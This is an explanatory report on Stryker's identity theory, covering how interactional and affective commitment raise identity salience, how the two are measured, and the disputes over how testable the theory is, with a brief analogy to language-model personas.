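# Interactional and Affective Commitment as Sources of Identity Salience

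## Roles, identities and the two kinds of commitment

Identity theory, a branch of sociological social psychology, deals with how people's relationships shape their sense of who they are, and how that sense guides what they do. The American sociologist Sheldon Stryker began it in 1968 with a question that Serpe and Stryker (2011) restate in *The Symbolic Interactionist Perspective and Identity Theory*: why does one man spend a free weekend afternoon taking his children to the zoo, while another spends it playing golf with his friends? Each man may be both a father and a golfer.

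Stryker's answer, which he developed over the following decades with Richard Serpe, was that the man at the zoo has more relationships that depend on his being a father, or that those relationships matter more to him. Stryker called this dependence "commitment". Interactional commitment is the number of such relationships, and affective commitment is their emotional importance. This explanation concerns the people around the man rather than a preference for zoos, and a researcher could check much of it without asking what he enjoys.

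### From "society" to something a survey can count

The idea behind the answer goes back to George Herbert Mead, a philosopher who taught at the University of Chicago in the early twentieth century. Mead argued that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others see them. Sociologists who built on his work became known as symbolic interactionists, and Serpe and Stryker summarize the premise they drew from him: society shapes self, which shapes social behaviour. Nobody can test this premise as it stands, because each of its three terms is too broad.

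Stryker's move was to swap each term for one well-defined piece of it, starting from the end of the chain. "Social behaviour" became role choice, meaning that a person opts to meet the expectations of one role when they could have met those of another. "Self" became identity salience, the likelihood that a person will bring a given identity into play across situations. "Society" became commitment. The theory in its smallest form is then:

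commitment → identity salience → role choice

This narrowing limits the theory to situations where people have some choice of role, so it explains little about a father on a compulsory Saturday shift. "Society" now covers only the few networks in which a person actually deals with others. Class, ethnicity and education still matter, but indirectly, by affecting who is likely to meet whom and therefore which relationships a person can have. Serpe and Stryker grant that selves and conduct also remake society, but they give society priority because everyone is born into relationships that already exist.

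Stryker had to replace Mead's view of the self as more or less a single thing, ideally a coherent one. That view cannot explain choosing the zoo over the golf course as the preference of one part of the self. Stryker instead followed the psychologist William James, who held in 1890 that people have as many social selves as there are distinct groups whose opinions they care about. If society consists of many partly separate networks, a self that reflects society will also have many parts, which may support each other or conflict.

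### Role, role identity, salience and prominence

Stryker and Burke (2000), in *The Past, Present, and Future of an Identity Theory*, distinguish three meanings of "identity" in social science: the culture of a people, identification with a social category, and the parts of a self made up of the meanings a person attaches to the roles they play. This report uses only the third meaning.

A role is a set of shared expectations attached to a social position. *Identity Theory*, by Stets and Serpe, gives the example of a student, whom people expect to attend classes, complete assignments and eventually earn a degree. A role identity is the set of meanings and expectations that a particular person has taken on as the holder of a role. For the man at the zoo, the role of father includes feeding the children, collecting them from school and attending the school play. His role identity might be that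 of the dependable father, or the fun one. Another father could face the same expectations and hold a different identity.

Serpe and Stryker hold that a person has an identity only if other people place them in a position and the person internalises that placement. A man whose children call him Dad, but who has never come to think of himself as a father, has the role without the identity. A man who longs for children but has none also lacks the identity, because other people do not place him in the position of father.

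The salience of an identity is how readily a person invokes it. Stets and Serpe describe a man giving a talk at a professional meeting, on a subject unrelated to families, who mentions that he has just become a grandfather. Nothing in the situation called for the remark, which suggests that the identity is salient for him. Identities can come up in unrelated situations because, on Serpe and Stryker's account, they are cognitive schemata, organised sets of beliefs that people carry from one situation to the next and use to interpret each one. A man with a highly salient father identity is more likely to see a free Saturday as a chance to do something with his children.

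Ranking a person's identities by salience gives a salience hierarchy. The zoo-goer might have father at the top, then golfer, then accountant. The ranking is probabilistic, so a single Saturday on the golf course would not refute it, though a year of such Saturdays might.

Salience is different from how important the man says fatherhood is to him, since someone can sincerely put fatherhood first and still talk about golf wherever he goes. Writers call this kind of importance prominence, importance or psychological centrality. The term "prominence" comes from the sociologists George McCall and J. L. Simmons, who in the 1960s proposed their own hierarchy, which ranks identities by how much each matters to a person's view of themselves.

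*Identity Salience and Identity Importance in Identity Theory* (Morris, 2013) looked for cases where the importance of an identity differs from its salience. Students at a large university and a neighbouring junior college wrote down their two most important roles, answered questions about each with an anonymous clicker, and then had to choose between them. Of the 1,049 who strongly agreed that the first role was very important to them, 402 (38 percent) chose the second. Morris concluded that importance and salience are separate processes. This is probably right, but the result supports it less strongly than it appears to, because a student could consistently give both roles the top rating and then choose the second. Salience is also the likelihood of acting on an identity across many situations, and one forced choice in a lecture hall is a limited measure of that.

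Research by Stryker and Serpe in 1994, which Stets and Serpe summarise, provides better support. Some of the identities studied, such as the athletic one, were both salient and central to how people saw themselves, but the academic identity was salient without being central. This is plausible, since new university students often talk about coursework with people they meet.

### What commitment means here

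Commitment, in Stryker's sense, is the degree to which a person's relationships depend on holding an identity. It can be understood as what the person would lose, in relationships or their value, by giving up the identity.

Suppose the man at the zoo stopped acting as a father. If he moved out, missed the school plays and never rang, he would lose the company of his children and quite possibly his wife, along with the parents he chats to at the school gate and the neighbour who shares the driving to swimming lessons. He would keep his colleagues and his brother, who knows him as a brother. Only the people he would lose count towards his commitment to being a father. They are his role-based others, the people he knows through that role.

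Serpe (1987), quoted by Morris, defines interactional commitment, also called extensiveness, as the number of social relationships associated with an identity. Stets and Serpe also include the number of interactions with the people in those relationships. If fatherhood connects the man to fifteen people and golf connects him to three, his interactional commitment to fatherhood is much higher, unless he sees the three golfers constantly and the fifteen hardly ever.

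Affective commitment, or intensiveness, is the emotional importance of those same relationships. Suppose the three golfers have been his friends since school and he would feel their loss deeply, while eleven of the fifteen are parents whose surnames he has never learned. Fatherhood may well still come out ahead, because his children are among the fifteen, but its lead is much smaller than a head count alone would suggest. The definitions don't specify how to weigh the two kinds of commitment against each other, so researchers have to find out which does more to raise salience.

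Stets and Serpe's version of affective commitment includes both the distress of losing people and how favourably a person thinks those people judge them in the role. The second part fits a little awkwardly with the idea of commitment as a cost, because a man can dread losing a father-in-law who thinks poorly of him as a son-in-law.

Affective commitment is also close to prominence, but it concerns how important the people connected to an identity are, while prominence concerns how important the identity itself is. Morris found it hard to imagine the two diverging, and in that survey they correlated at 0.44 for the first role and 0.50 for the second, the strongest relationships in the data. But a correlation of 0.50 means that each measure accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A man could adore his wife's family, for example, and give no thought to being a son-in-law.

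Commitment in Stryker's sense depends on the relationships tied to an identity, whereas in everyday speech the word usually means dedication. A golfer who practises alone every morning is dedicated to golf, but has almost no commitment in Stryker's sense if no relationship depends on it. A churchgoer who has quietly stopped believing, but whose friends all come from the congregation, has a great deal.

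Stryker's "affective commitment" can also be confused with a term from workplace psychology. In John Meyer and Natalie Allen's well-known model of organisational commitment, "affective commitment" means an employee's emotional attachment to the employer, whereas Stryker's term refers to attachment to the people known through a role. Meyer and Allen's "continuance commitment", which concerns what employees believe they would lose by leaving, is closer to Stryker's general idea of commitment, although it includes pay and pensions as well as relationships.

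Even within identity theory, "commitment" has a second meaning. Peter Burke, who developed the strand concerned with how people keep others' views of them in line with their own, uses it for how hard a person works to achieve that match. Stets and Serpe regard the two senses as complementary, but they are different quantities. From here on, "commitment" is used in Stryker's sense.

### Kornhauser's radicals

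Stryker's use of "commitment" follows William Kornhauser, a sociologist at Berkeley, whose study of political activists appeared in Arnold Rose's collection *Human Behavior and Social Processes* (1962), which also included a chapter by Stryker. Kornhauser wanted to know why some leaders of tiny revolutionary parties in Chicago stayed on when revolution was plainly not coming. He gathered sixty case histories. Thirty came from Communist and Trotskyist groups and covered twenty active leaders and ten people who had left. The other thirty, split the same way, came from the Independent Voters of Illinois, the city's main liberal organisation.

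Kornhauser held that a commitment consists of the relations that build up around a course of action, so that changing course means changing those relations too. "We may feel committed and yet not be committed," he wrote. People can also be committed without feeling it, and they often discover how committed they are only when they try to leave.

One leader's history shows how the binding works. He joined a radical party as a young man, soon got a job on its staff, and changed his name at the party's direction. He then married a woman who also worked for the party, dropped his friends outside it and gave up the idea of another career. By that point, doubting the party's programme meant putting his marriage, his income and his whole social life in question. If he left, other members would treat him as a renegade. The liberals had nothing like this at stake, because their friends held varied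 political views and their careers lay elsewhere. When work or family demanded more of their time, those without close friends in the organisation gradually left.

The study is limited evidence because it is small and Kornhauser found the leavers by asking the leaders who had stayed. The interviews also don't show whether weaker ties or lost hope came first. Most of the former radicals had talked over leaving with close friends in the party, and left at about the same time as those friends. That fits the idea that ties hold people in place. But leavers had usually lost hope in the party's future too, and people who have lost hope may let their party friendships lapse. Kornhauser thought that political despair and the pull of ordinary life probably grew together. One man left knowing that he would lose his closest friends, so the prospect of losing close friends doesn't make leaving impossible.

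Kornhauser measured the strength of a commitment by how many areas of life it governed, and set out to explain why people stayed or quit. Stryker kept Kornhauser's central idea but focused on relationships within a network, and placed identity salience between those relationships and conduct. The Chicago interviews include no measure of salience, so evidence for that intermediate step had to come from elsewhere.

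A count of role-based others also leaves out the lack of any outside ties, which held the radicals in the party as much as their ties inside it did. A father with fifteen ties through his children and no others gets the same score as one who also has a hundred ties through work, though the first has proportionally far more to lose. Comparing a man's commitment to fatherhood with his commitment to his other identities captures some of this difference.

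Stryker first gave a minimal statement of the theory in a 1968 article for researchers on the family, which also posed the zoo and golf question. His 1980 book, *Symbolic Interactionism: A Social Structural Version*, set out the wider framework. Morris takes his description of affective commitment from this book, quoting its phrase about the "importance" of the others to whom a position connects someone. Stryker and Serpe (1982) conducted the first empirical test in *Commitment, Identity Salience, and Role Behavior*, applying the chain to religious identity and finding the links it predicts.

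### How language models are trained

A language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. In the first stage, pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Because so many different people wrote that text, the model learns to continue a passage in almost anyone's voice. A recognisable character that it can produce this way is called a persona. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on a much smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which a helpful assistant answers a user. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, a person or a program scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model ordinarily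 replies as the helpful assistant, although a user can often get another persona, such as a pirate, by asking. A persona's likelihood of appearing across situations is roughly comparable to the salience of an identity. The model has no obvious counterpart to a spouse or a golf partner, but good scores in training may depend on a single persona in a great many situations, or in a few that affect the scores heavily. Interactional and affective commitment differ in a similar way, since the first concerns the number of relationships tied to an identity and the second concerns their importance.

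## Why ties to others should make an identity salient

The argument that commitment produces salience starts with relationships that last only as long as a person keeps playing a certain role. Someone who gives up the role loses relationships they value. People tend to carry into new situations the identities they would lose a lot by giving up. So the more a person's relationships depend on an identity, and the more those relationships matter, the more salient the identity will be. Stets and Serpe summarize the argument by saying that an identity will be salient when a person's ties to particular others depend on playing it out. Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others.

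### From losing people to carrying an identity

The easiest step to defend is that relationships depend on roles. Many roles come in pairs, such as teacher and student, and the person in each role expects something of the other. A piano teacher who stops teaching will soon stop seeing her pupils. Some relationships depend on a role more than others. A mother may go on ringing a son who never rings back, while a tennis player who misses three Saturdays may find that his doubles partner has replaced him. Serpe and Stryker allow for this by treating commitment as a matter of degree.

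The theory mostly assumes that people are worse off when they lose relationships. Jake Frederick (2014), who set out the theory as nine propositions in *Identity Theory*, an entry in the online collection Wikitheoria, lists among its conditions that people prefer supportive responses to unsupportive ones. This is a reasonable assumption about most people most of the time, but it works less well for someone who would be glad to lose all the relationships concerned. People may also not know what they stand to lose. This is a problem for the rest of the argument, because nobody can deliberately protect a relationship without knowing that it is at risk.

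The argument is weakest where it moves from what people would lose by giving up an identity to their carrying that identity into other situations. The grandfather who mentioned his new grandchild in a talk to fellow professionals would have lost no relationships by leaving the grandchild out, since nobody in the audience would have dropped him and his family would never have known. A wish to avoid losing people therefore can't by itself explain the remark. Serpe and Stryker's view of identities as schemata explains how people can carry an identity from the family to a conference, but not why they should most readily carry the identities that the most relationships depend on.

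Practice might explain why ties to others make an identity salient. A man whose children, in-laws and neighbours all treat him as a father spends much of his week thinking as one, and ideas he uses often come to mind more easily in other situations. This would happen even if he had no idea what he stood to lose. It fits one of Frederick's propositions, that an identity becomes more salient as more people in the network hold related identities that are highly salient to them. For example, a man whose wife often thinks of herself as a mother will get a lot of practice thinking as a father.

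Worry and planning could also make an identity salient, for the relationships that matter most. A father who spends his commute working out how to be home by bedtime is thinking as a father even though his children aren't there. Serpe and Stryker report a 1991 study by Serpe in which students who spent more time thinking about and planning a role had a more salient identity for that role. Practice depends on how many people treat someone as a father and how often, so interactional commitment should be the better predictor of salience if practice matters more than worry. If worry matters more, affective commitment should predict better.

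Frederick's list also links commitment to salience through approval. Greater commitment to an identity leads to a more positive evaluation of it, which makes it more salient. The list doesn't specify whether the evaluation is the person's own or other people's. It also includes a direct link from commitment to salience. It makes sense to state this link separately, because two links that hold only as tendencies don't guarantee a third. If commitment correlated at 0.5 with evaluation, and evaluation at 0.5 with salience, the correlation between commitment and salience could still lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. To find out whether commitment goes with salience, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

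### Why commitment comes first

A salient identity could also lead to commitment. For example, a woman who already thinks of herself as a runner might join a club and make a dozen running friends. One of Frederick's propositions holds that people seek out opportunities to perform the roles behind their salient identities. Because those opportunities usually involve other people, this effect is almost unavoidable. Stryker and Serpe accept this feedback but still put commitment before salience.

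Their main reason, that everyone is born into existing relationships, is sound but limited. A child is a daughter to her parents before she has any idea of herself as one. But this reason applies to the first identities a person acquires, and hardly to the runner, who chose her club at thirty-five. Putting commitment first is also partly a convenience, because commitment and salience shape each other and a theorist has to start somewhere.

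A better reason is that people's relationships have causes other than their identities. Stets and Serpe give the example of someone who had few chances of education after high school and is therefore unlikely to form strong relationships with professionally trained people, even though they might have readily taken to a professional identity. Similarly, employers decide who shares an office, and parents meet at the school gate because they live in the same catchment area. To the extent that class, schooling and chance determine whom people meet, commitment varies for reasons outside the self, so it makes sense to treat it as a cause of salience. This argument is more convincing for jobs and families than for hobbies, where people have more choice over whom they spend time with. Serpe followed students through their first term at university and found that commitment and salience influenced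 each other, but that commitment had the stronger effect.

### Putting numbers on the exit cost

Stryker's definitions treat commitment as a cost, and they suggest a simple formula. It is a gloss on those definitions, offered as an illustration, and neither Stryker nor Serpe proposed it. For a person with n relationships, the exit cost of an identity is:

exit cost = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Each s is the share of one relationship that the person would lose by leaving the identity. It is 1 if the relationship would end, 0 if it would continue unchanged, and in between if the two people would see less of each other. Each w is the weight of that relationship. Setting every weight to 1 gives interactional commitment as a count of relationships. Weighting each relationship by its emotional importance gives affective commitment.

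Suppose a hospital pharmacist called Ruth has many weak ties through work and a few strong ones through being a mother. If she left pharmacy, she would keep in touch a little with most of her thirty colleagues, so the share of each relationship lost is 0.8. Each of these relationships has an emotional weight of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If she gave up being a mother, she would lose her two children entirely, most of her marriage, and about half of her relationship with each of her parents-in-law.

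| Identity | Relationships | Share lost | Emotional weight | Interactional commitment | Affective commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 30 colleagues | 0.8 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Mother | 2 children | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Mother | Husband | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Mother | 2 parents-in-law | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Mother, total** | 5 people | | | **3.8** | **32** |

Ruth's pharmacist identity leads on interactional commitment, 24 to 3.8, while her mother identity leads on affective commitment, 32 to 24. If a stranger on a train asks Ruth about herself, the theory doesn't firmly predict which identity she will mention first, because it doesn't specify how much a strong tie counts relative to a weak one.

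The affective ranking is also fragile. If the weight of each colleague rises from 1 to 1.5, the pharmacist identity scores 36 and ranks first again. The calculation assumes that ten slight acquaintances add up to one child, which is implausible and which nothing in a ten-point scale of closeness justifies. A researcher could avoid the problem by using an average instead of a total. The average weight of the relationships Ruth would lose is then about 8.4 for the mother identity and 1 for the pharmacist identity, and no number of extra colleagues at that weight would close the gap. But averaging ignores the number of relationships, so a man with one adored friend at the chess club would score higher than a man with six friends there, five adored and one merely liked.

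Even interactional commitment alone can rank either of Ruth's identities first, because its definition covers both the number of relationships and the amount of interaction. Counting people puts her pharmacist identity first. But suppose she spends an hour a week with each colleague and each parent-in-law, and twenty-five hours with her husband and with each child. Weighting each relationship by those hours leaves the pharmacist identity at 24 but raises the mother identity to 71, which puts it first.

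The losses from giving up different identities can't always be added together. The radical leader in Kornhauser's study whose wife worked for the party might have lost her by leaving the party or by failing as a husband. Losing her counts toward the loss from giving up either identity, so adding the two totals would count her twice.

### A hated job and a private vocation

Suppose that Ruth comes to hate pharmacy. She still has her thirty colleagues, so her interactional commitment is still 24, and on Stryker's account the identity should remain fairly salient. This is plausible because people who hate their jobs often talk about them at dinner, and complaining about work brings the identity into play as much as boasting does. But salience is also supposed to lead to role choice, and Ruth is very unlikely to volunteer for an extra Saturday in the dispensary. A hated job can therefore make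 a person more likely to raise an identity in conversation and less likely to act on it when free to do otherwise. Anyone testing the theory on such people would need to decide beforehand which of the two to count as salience.

How Ruth's affective commitment changes depends on what she hates about the job. If she hates the dispensing, and her colleagues have become comrades with a weight of 3 each, her affective commitment triples to 72. If she hates her colleagues, their weights might fall below zero, and leaving would be a relief instead of a loss. Under Frederick's explanation, which relies on approval, her identity as a pharmacist should lose salience as she comes to dislike it if the evaluation that matters is her own, even though all thirty relationships still depend on that identity. Her salary may keep her in the job, but it isn't part of commitment in Stryker's sense.

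A poet who writes every morning before work and shows the poems to nobody presents the opposite difficulty. No relationship depends on the poems, so the poet would lose none by giving up writing, however relationships are weighted. By this argument the poet identity should have low salience, yet such a person may well look for material on every bus journey.

Stryker's defenders can reply that, under the theory's rule, nobody has an identity until other people place them in a position. Nobody has placed the secret poet, so there is no poet identity for the theory to explain. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by a vocation. Defenders could also count imagined readers, or dead poets whose approval the writer would like, as ties to others. But that would make the prediction impossible to refute, because anyone can imagine any number of readers.

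The more sensible reply is that commitment raises salience but isn't its only source, so one devoted poet who writes alone doesn't refute the argument. The argument still implies that, among people equally devoted to poetry, those with friends in a workshop should generally bring it up more often, and in more kinds of company, than those who write alone. If a survey found no difference, or found that the solitary poets brought it up more, that would count against the argument.

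### Ties to people and ties to meanings

By the definition in Peter Burke and Donald Reitzes's *An Identity Theory Approach to Commitment* (1991), the poet is committed. Burke and Reitzes observed that earlier writers had tended to treat commitment as a tie to a line of activity, to an organisation or, as Stryker did, to particular role partners. They argued that commitment connects a person to an identity, meaning a stable set of meanings about who the person is, and that consistent activity follows from those meanings. The poet writes every morning because that is what being a poet means to them, whether or not anyone else is involved.

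A study of college students found that commitment to being a student had several independent bases, with both cognitive and socioemotional components. The link between students' identity and their performance in the role was also stronger among those with higher commitment. On this finding, if two students both see themselves as hard-working, the study habits of the more committed one should fit that description better.

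In Stryker's theory, more commitment moves an identity up the salience hierarchy, so the person invokes it more often, whereas Burke and Reitzes argue that it makes people act more in line with what the identity means to them. The student result is compatible with both views, because a student might live up to the identity conscientiously on campus and never mention it elsewhere.

The two accounts are easiest to tell apart when a person loses her ties to others but keeps the meanings she attaches to the identity. For example, a violinist might move to a city where she knows no other musicians. On Stryker's account, her identity as a violinist should become less salient unless she finds new people who depend on her playing. On Burke and Reitzes's account, she should look for a quartet because she still sees herself as a violinist. Both could easily happen, one after the other. If she finds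 a quartet within a month, an interviewer who meets her a year later will find that she has plenty of ties and a salient identity, but won't be able to tell which sustained the other.

### Emotion as an amplifier

Mead pictured a person as something like a scientist running an experiment, and Serpe and Stryker concede that models of this kind tend to neglect emotion. Stryker (2004), in *Integrating Emotion into Identity Theory*, tried to correct this by asking how emotion affects commitment, salience and role performance, and how each of those affects emotion in return. He also treated lasting social sentiments separately from emotional outbursts. A father's steady affection for his children would be a sentiment, and his sudden tears at the school play would be an outburst.

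Serpe and Stryker sum up this work as the idea that emotion is "an amplifier of commitment". A literal amplifier strengthens a signal that is already there, and the emotional weights in the exit-cost formula work the same way. Doubling every weight doubles the exit cost, but the exit cost stays at zero for someone with no relationships at stake, however strongly they feel. The secret poet's passion for poetry would then not make being a poet any more salient. If emotion could instead raise salience directly, passion alone might be enough, and relationships would be only one source of salience among others.

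The identity variables can also influence emotion. A man who spends every Sunday with the same cycling group will probably grow fond of some of its members, so interactional commitment can lead to affective commitment over time. Affective commitment can also increase interactional commitment, as when he starts coming on Wednesdays too because he likes them. If a survey finds that the two kinds of commitment rise together, this process may be the reason, and it would then be hard to tell which of them made him likely to talk about cycling in unrelated settings, such as weddings.

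### The argument over what the theory claims

In 2020, proponents of the theory still held that an identity is likely to be salient when a person's ties depend on enacting it and the person values those ties. This version requires both dependence and value, much as the formula multiplies a share by a weight. Proponents also held that commitment and salience raise each other.

That same year, researchers argued openly about whether the theory was clear enough to test. In *Identity Theory: Analysis and Reconstruction*, Frederick and the sociologist Barry Markovsky checked whether the theory's terms had consistent meanings and whether its key arguments were logically valid (Markovsky and Frederick 2020). They found significant gaps and ambiguities in the core of the theory and proposed additions to fix them. They worried that if a theory doesn't strictly imply a prediction, a survey that confirms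 the prediction doesn't support the theory.

Stets, Burke and colleagues (2020), including Serpe, defended the theory in *Getting Identity Theory (IT) Right*. They set out definitions, propositions linking the main ideas, and scope conditions, the circumstances in which the theory is meant to apply. By Markovsky's account, they considered the reconstruction flawed and unnecessary because its writers had not understood the theory, whose parts were scattered across hundreds of publications. Markovsky (2020) replied in *Where Is "IT" (Identity Theory)?* that this scattering was the problem, and that the terms were "so open to interpretation as to permit mutually contradictory implications".

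Markovsky has a point that the argument linking commitment to salience is ambiguous. Which of Ruth's two identities has more interactional commitment depends on whether one counts people or hours, and the definition allows both. Her hatred of pharmacy should lower that identity's salience if her own evaluation is a necessary step, but need not otherwise. Still, every version of the argument implies that an identity should become more salient, other things being equal, when more relationships depend on it and the person spends more time and invests more feeling in them. The versions make different predictions for people like Ruth, who have many ties through one identity and strong ties through another.

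The theory's proponents still describe its history as steady accumulation. Serpe received the 2025 Cooley-Mead Award, a prize in sociological social psychology (*Meet Richard T. Serpe*). *The Long Run* (2026), the published Cooley-Mead Address, traces five decades of identity theory through replication, refinement and new ideas. Replication helps most when researchers measure the same thing each time, and asking Ruth how many people she knows through pharmacy measures something different from asking how much she would miss them.

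## How the two kinds of commitment are measured

Researchers usually measure commitment with six questions, three for each kind. According to Stets and Serpe, researchers measure interactional commitment by asking people how often they do things with others connected to an identity, and how much time and money they spend on activities related to it. For affective commitment, they ask people how close they are to those others, how important the others are to them, and how much they would miss them if they could no longer spend time together. To measure salience, they have people imagine meeting someone for the first time, such as a co-worker or a friend, and rate how certain they are that they would mention the identity. The scale runs from "almost certainly would not" to "almost certainly would".

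The exact wording varies. In one panel survey, American science undergraduates rated from 0 to 10 how much they would miss other science students if they lost contact, how close they were to them and how important they were to them. They also reported how often they socialised with other science students, how many hours a week they spent with them, and how much of their money went on socialising with them. For salience, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to mention wanting to be a scientist to a co-worker, a person of the opposite sex, a friend of a close friend and a friend of a family member.

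### Scoring Ruth

Suppose that Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, takes a version of this survey adapted to pharmacy, at a time when she still likes her job. Her answers might be these:

| Measure | Question | Ruth's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | How often do you do things with other pharmacy staff? (1 = daily, 7 = never) | 1 | +1 |
| Interactional | How many hours a week do you spend with them? | 30 | +1 |
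| Interactional | How much of your money do you spend socialising with them? (1 = almost all, 7 = almost none) | 7 | −1 |
| Affective | How much would you miss them? (0 to 10) | 2 | 2 |
| Affective | How close are you to them? (0 to 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Affective | How important are they to you? (0 to 10) | 3 | 3 |
| Salience | Would you mention being a pharmacist to a co-worker? (0 to 10) | 10 | 10 |
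| Salience | To a man you had just met? | 6 | 6 |
| Salience | To a friend of a close friend? | 7 | 7 |
| Salience | To a friend of a family member? | 5 | 5 |

The affective and salience scores are simple averages, 2 and 7. The interactional answers need more work because they are in different units. On two of the questions a low number means more involvement, so the researcher first reverses those answers by subtracting them from 8. Ruth's 1 for frequency becomes 7, and her 7 for money becomes 1. The researcher then subtracts the sample's average from each answer and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose the pharmacists in the sample average 5 on frequency, 20 hours and 2 on money, with standard deviations of 2, 10 and 1. Ruth's three scores are then:

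(7 − 5) / 2 = 1  
(30 − 20) / 10 = 1  
(1 − 2) / 1 = −1

Their average is 0.33, so Ruth has slightly more interactional commitment than the typical pharmacist in the sample. The calculation doesn't include her thirty colleagues.

The researchers who surveyed the science students used a more elaborate statistical model. It treats the answers to related questions as imperfect measures of one underlying quantity and gives more weight to the answers that best reflect it. For someone like Ruth, the result would probably be much the same.

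Ruth's salience score of 7 doesn't show where pharmacist ranks in her salience hierarchy. Pharmacist would rank below mother if she scored 9 as a mother, but above it if she scored 4. Researchers can use surveys that ask about only one identity, as the science survey did, to compare people but not to rank one person's identities.

### What the six questions leave out

The six questions roughly measure how much a person's relationships matter to them. They measure very little of the rest of the exit-cost formula, which also includes the number of relationships and the share of each that the person would lose.

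Time is a fair measure of how much people interact, but not of how many relationships they have. Ruth would get the same score whether she spent her thirty hours with thirty colleagues or with one. Morris acknowledged this problem with his own measure, how often people were active in a role.

Money is a worse measure than time. Skiing costs more than singing in a choir, so a skier with two friends on the slopes could outscore a singer with forty friends in the choir. If the questions cover all time and money spent on activities related to an identity, the golfer who practises alone every morning will score high on two of the three measures, although no relationship depends on his golf. The science survey avoided this problem because its questions covered only time spent with other science students and money spent socialising with them.

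A more serious gap is that none of the questions establishes whether a relationship depends on the identity. That dependence is the core of Stryker's definition, but researchers using these questions have to assume it. For example, a chemistry student who shares a flat with three other chemists may score high on both kinds of commitment because she spends every evening with them and would miss them badly. But if she switched to history, she would still live in the flat and might lose none of them.

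The question about how much respondents would miss people comes closest to measuring exit cost, because it has them imagine a loss. But it assumes the loss, while exit cost also depends on whether giving up the identity would cause it. In the formula, this means measuring the weight of the relationships and setting the share lost to 1 in every case. Researchers could fill the gap by asking science students how many of their friends on the course they would expect to see regularly a year after leaving it. The answers would still be forecasts, and Kornhauser's radicals might well have got such forecasts wrong.

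The affective questions also cover everyone in a role at once. If one of Ruth's thirty colleagues were her best friend, she would have to decide whether to answer "how close are you to them?" with a 10 for the friend, a 1 for everyone else, or something in between. Most people would probably give a rough average, which again doesn't reflect the number of relationships.

None of the three standard questions covers how favourably a person thinks others judge them in the role, although Stets and Serpe include this in affective commitment. The omission matters little if commitment means what a person would lose by giving up the role.

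### Whom would you tell?

The salience questions are all about talking to people, so they may partly measure sociability. An outgoing person might readily tell a stranger about her job, her children and her allotment, and so score high on every identity. She probably also spends more time with colleagues and other parents. Commitment and salience would then rise together across people even if neither affected the other. One remedy is to ask each person about several identities and compare each score with that person's own average. If Ruth averages 8 across her identities, her 7 for pharmacist is low for her, even if it is higher than a shy colleague's score.

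Some identities also come up more easily than others, whatever a person's commitments. Strangers often ask what someone does for a living but seldom whether they are a son-in-law. The co-worker question makes little sense for a job, because Ruth's co-workers already know she is a pharmacist. Leaving out the question lowers her salience score from 7 to 6.

When affective commitment appears to predict salience better than interactional commitment does, part of the difference may come from the answer scales. In the science survey, students answered both the affective and the salience questions on scales from 0 to 10, but reported interaction in other units. Some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, and this habit would raise the correlation between affective commitment and salience more than the correlation between interactional commitment and salience.

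*Chronic and contextual identity salience* (2024) argues that questions about disclosure underestimate the salience of stigmatised identities, since someone who hides being gay may think about it a great deal, especially if hiding it takes effort. The paper introduces a questionnaire of six statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Three concern how constantly they think about an identity (chronic salience), and three concern thinking about it only when something in the situation prompts them (contextual salience). The researchers developed the questionnaire with 414 gay men and then tested it on 1,069 people from sexual and gender minorities, nearly all of them in Australia. When 318 of them answered again about four months later, their scores were very stable.

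The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. People who were more inclined to conceal their identity did not report thinking about it more constantly. They were slightly more likely to report thinking about it only when prompted, and the two kinds of salience together accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in concealment. But the questions on concealment were mostly about how private people wanted to be, so they may have missed people who worked hard every day to hide their identity.

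The new questionnaire also departs from Stryker's definition of salience, because a person can think about an identity all day without acting on it. Thinking about an identity is still part of bringing it into play if people use identities to interpret situations. Chronic salience also correlated with existing measures of centrality at 0.47 to 0.72, although the highest correlations were with measures that included questions about how often people think of the identity. A researcher who used this questionnaire to avoid measuring sociability might end up measuring something closer to prominence.

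Identity theorists have kept working on these concepts. The collection edited by Stets, Reichelmann and Kiecolt (2023) includes a chapter by Peter Burke on how to conceptualise prominence, salience and commitment. *Advances in Identity Theory* (2024) reviews a decade of changes to the theory, including new conceptions of prominence and salience.

### Merging the two kinds

Researchers first treated commitment as a single variable. Later analyses showed that the questions fell into two related clusters, one about interaction and one about feeling, and that each had its own effect on salience. In the science survey, interactional and affective commitment correlated at 0.70 among the 892 students whose answers the researchers analysed. They considered this high enough to merge the two into a single measure again.

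At a correlation of 0.70, each kind of commitment accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Other studies have typically found a correlation of around 0.40, which corresponds to about a sixth. Part of the difference may arise because the statistical model used for the science students removes random error from the answers. Simple averages leave that error in, which weakens correlations. If 30 percent of the variation in each simple average were random error, an underlying correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.49.

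The choice of questions probably also affects how strongly the two kinds of commitment correlate. Students mostly choose whom they socialise with, and they choose people they like, so a question about socialising partly measures affection too. Ruth doesn't choose who works in the dispensary. At the other extreme, Morris found a correlation of just 0.05. He used a single question for each kind of commitment, and his question about interaction was about time in the role and didn't mention other people.

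Merging the two kinds of commitment into one measure hides the difference between people who are high on one and people who are high on the other. One student might spend thirty hours a week in a laboratory with people she would hardly miss, while another sees three science students on Sundays and would be heartbroken to lose them. Both might score near the middle on the merged measure. Comparing the salience of their science identities would help to show whether practice matters more than worry and planning. With the merged measure, researchers can show that commitment as a whole predicts later salience, as it did in this survey, but they can't distinguish between these explanations.

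The researchers had a sensible reason to merge the two measures of commitment. The separate effects of closely correlated predictors are hard to estimate. At a correlation of 0.70, the margin of error around each effect is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated. A sample of 892 was probably large enough to estimate the effects separately anyway. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether joining a science-training programme increased students' commitment, and through it their identity salience and their intention to become scientists. One overall measure was enough for that, though it is less useful to a university deciding whether to pay for large social events or for small groups in which students might become close friends.

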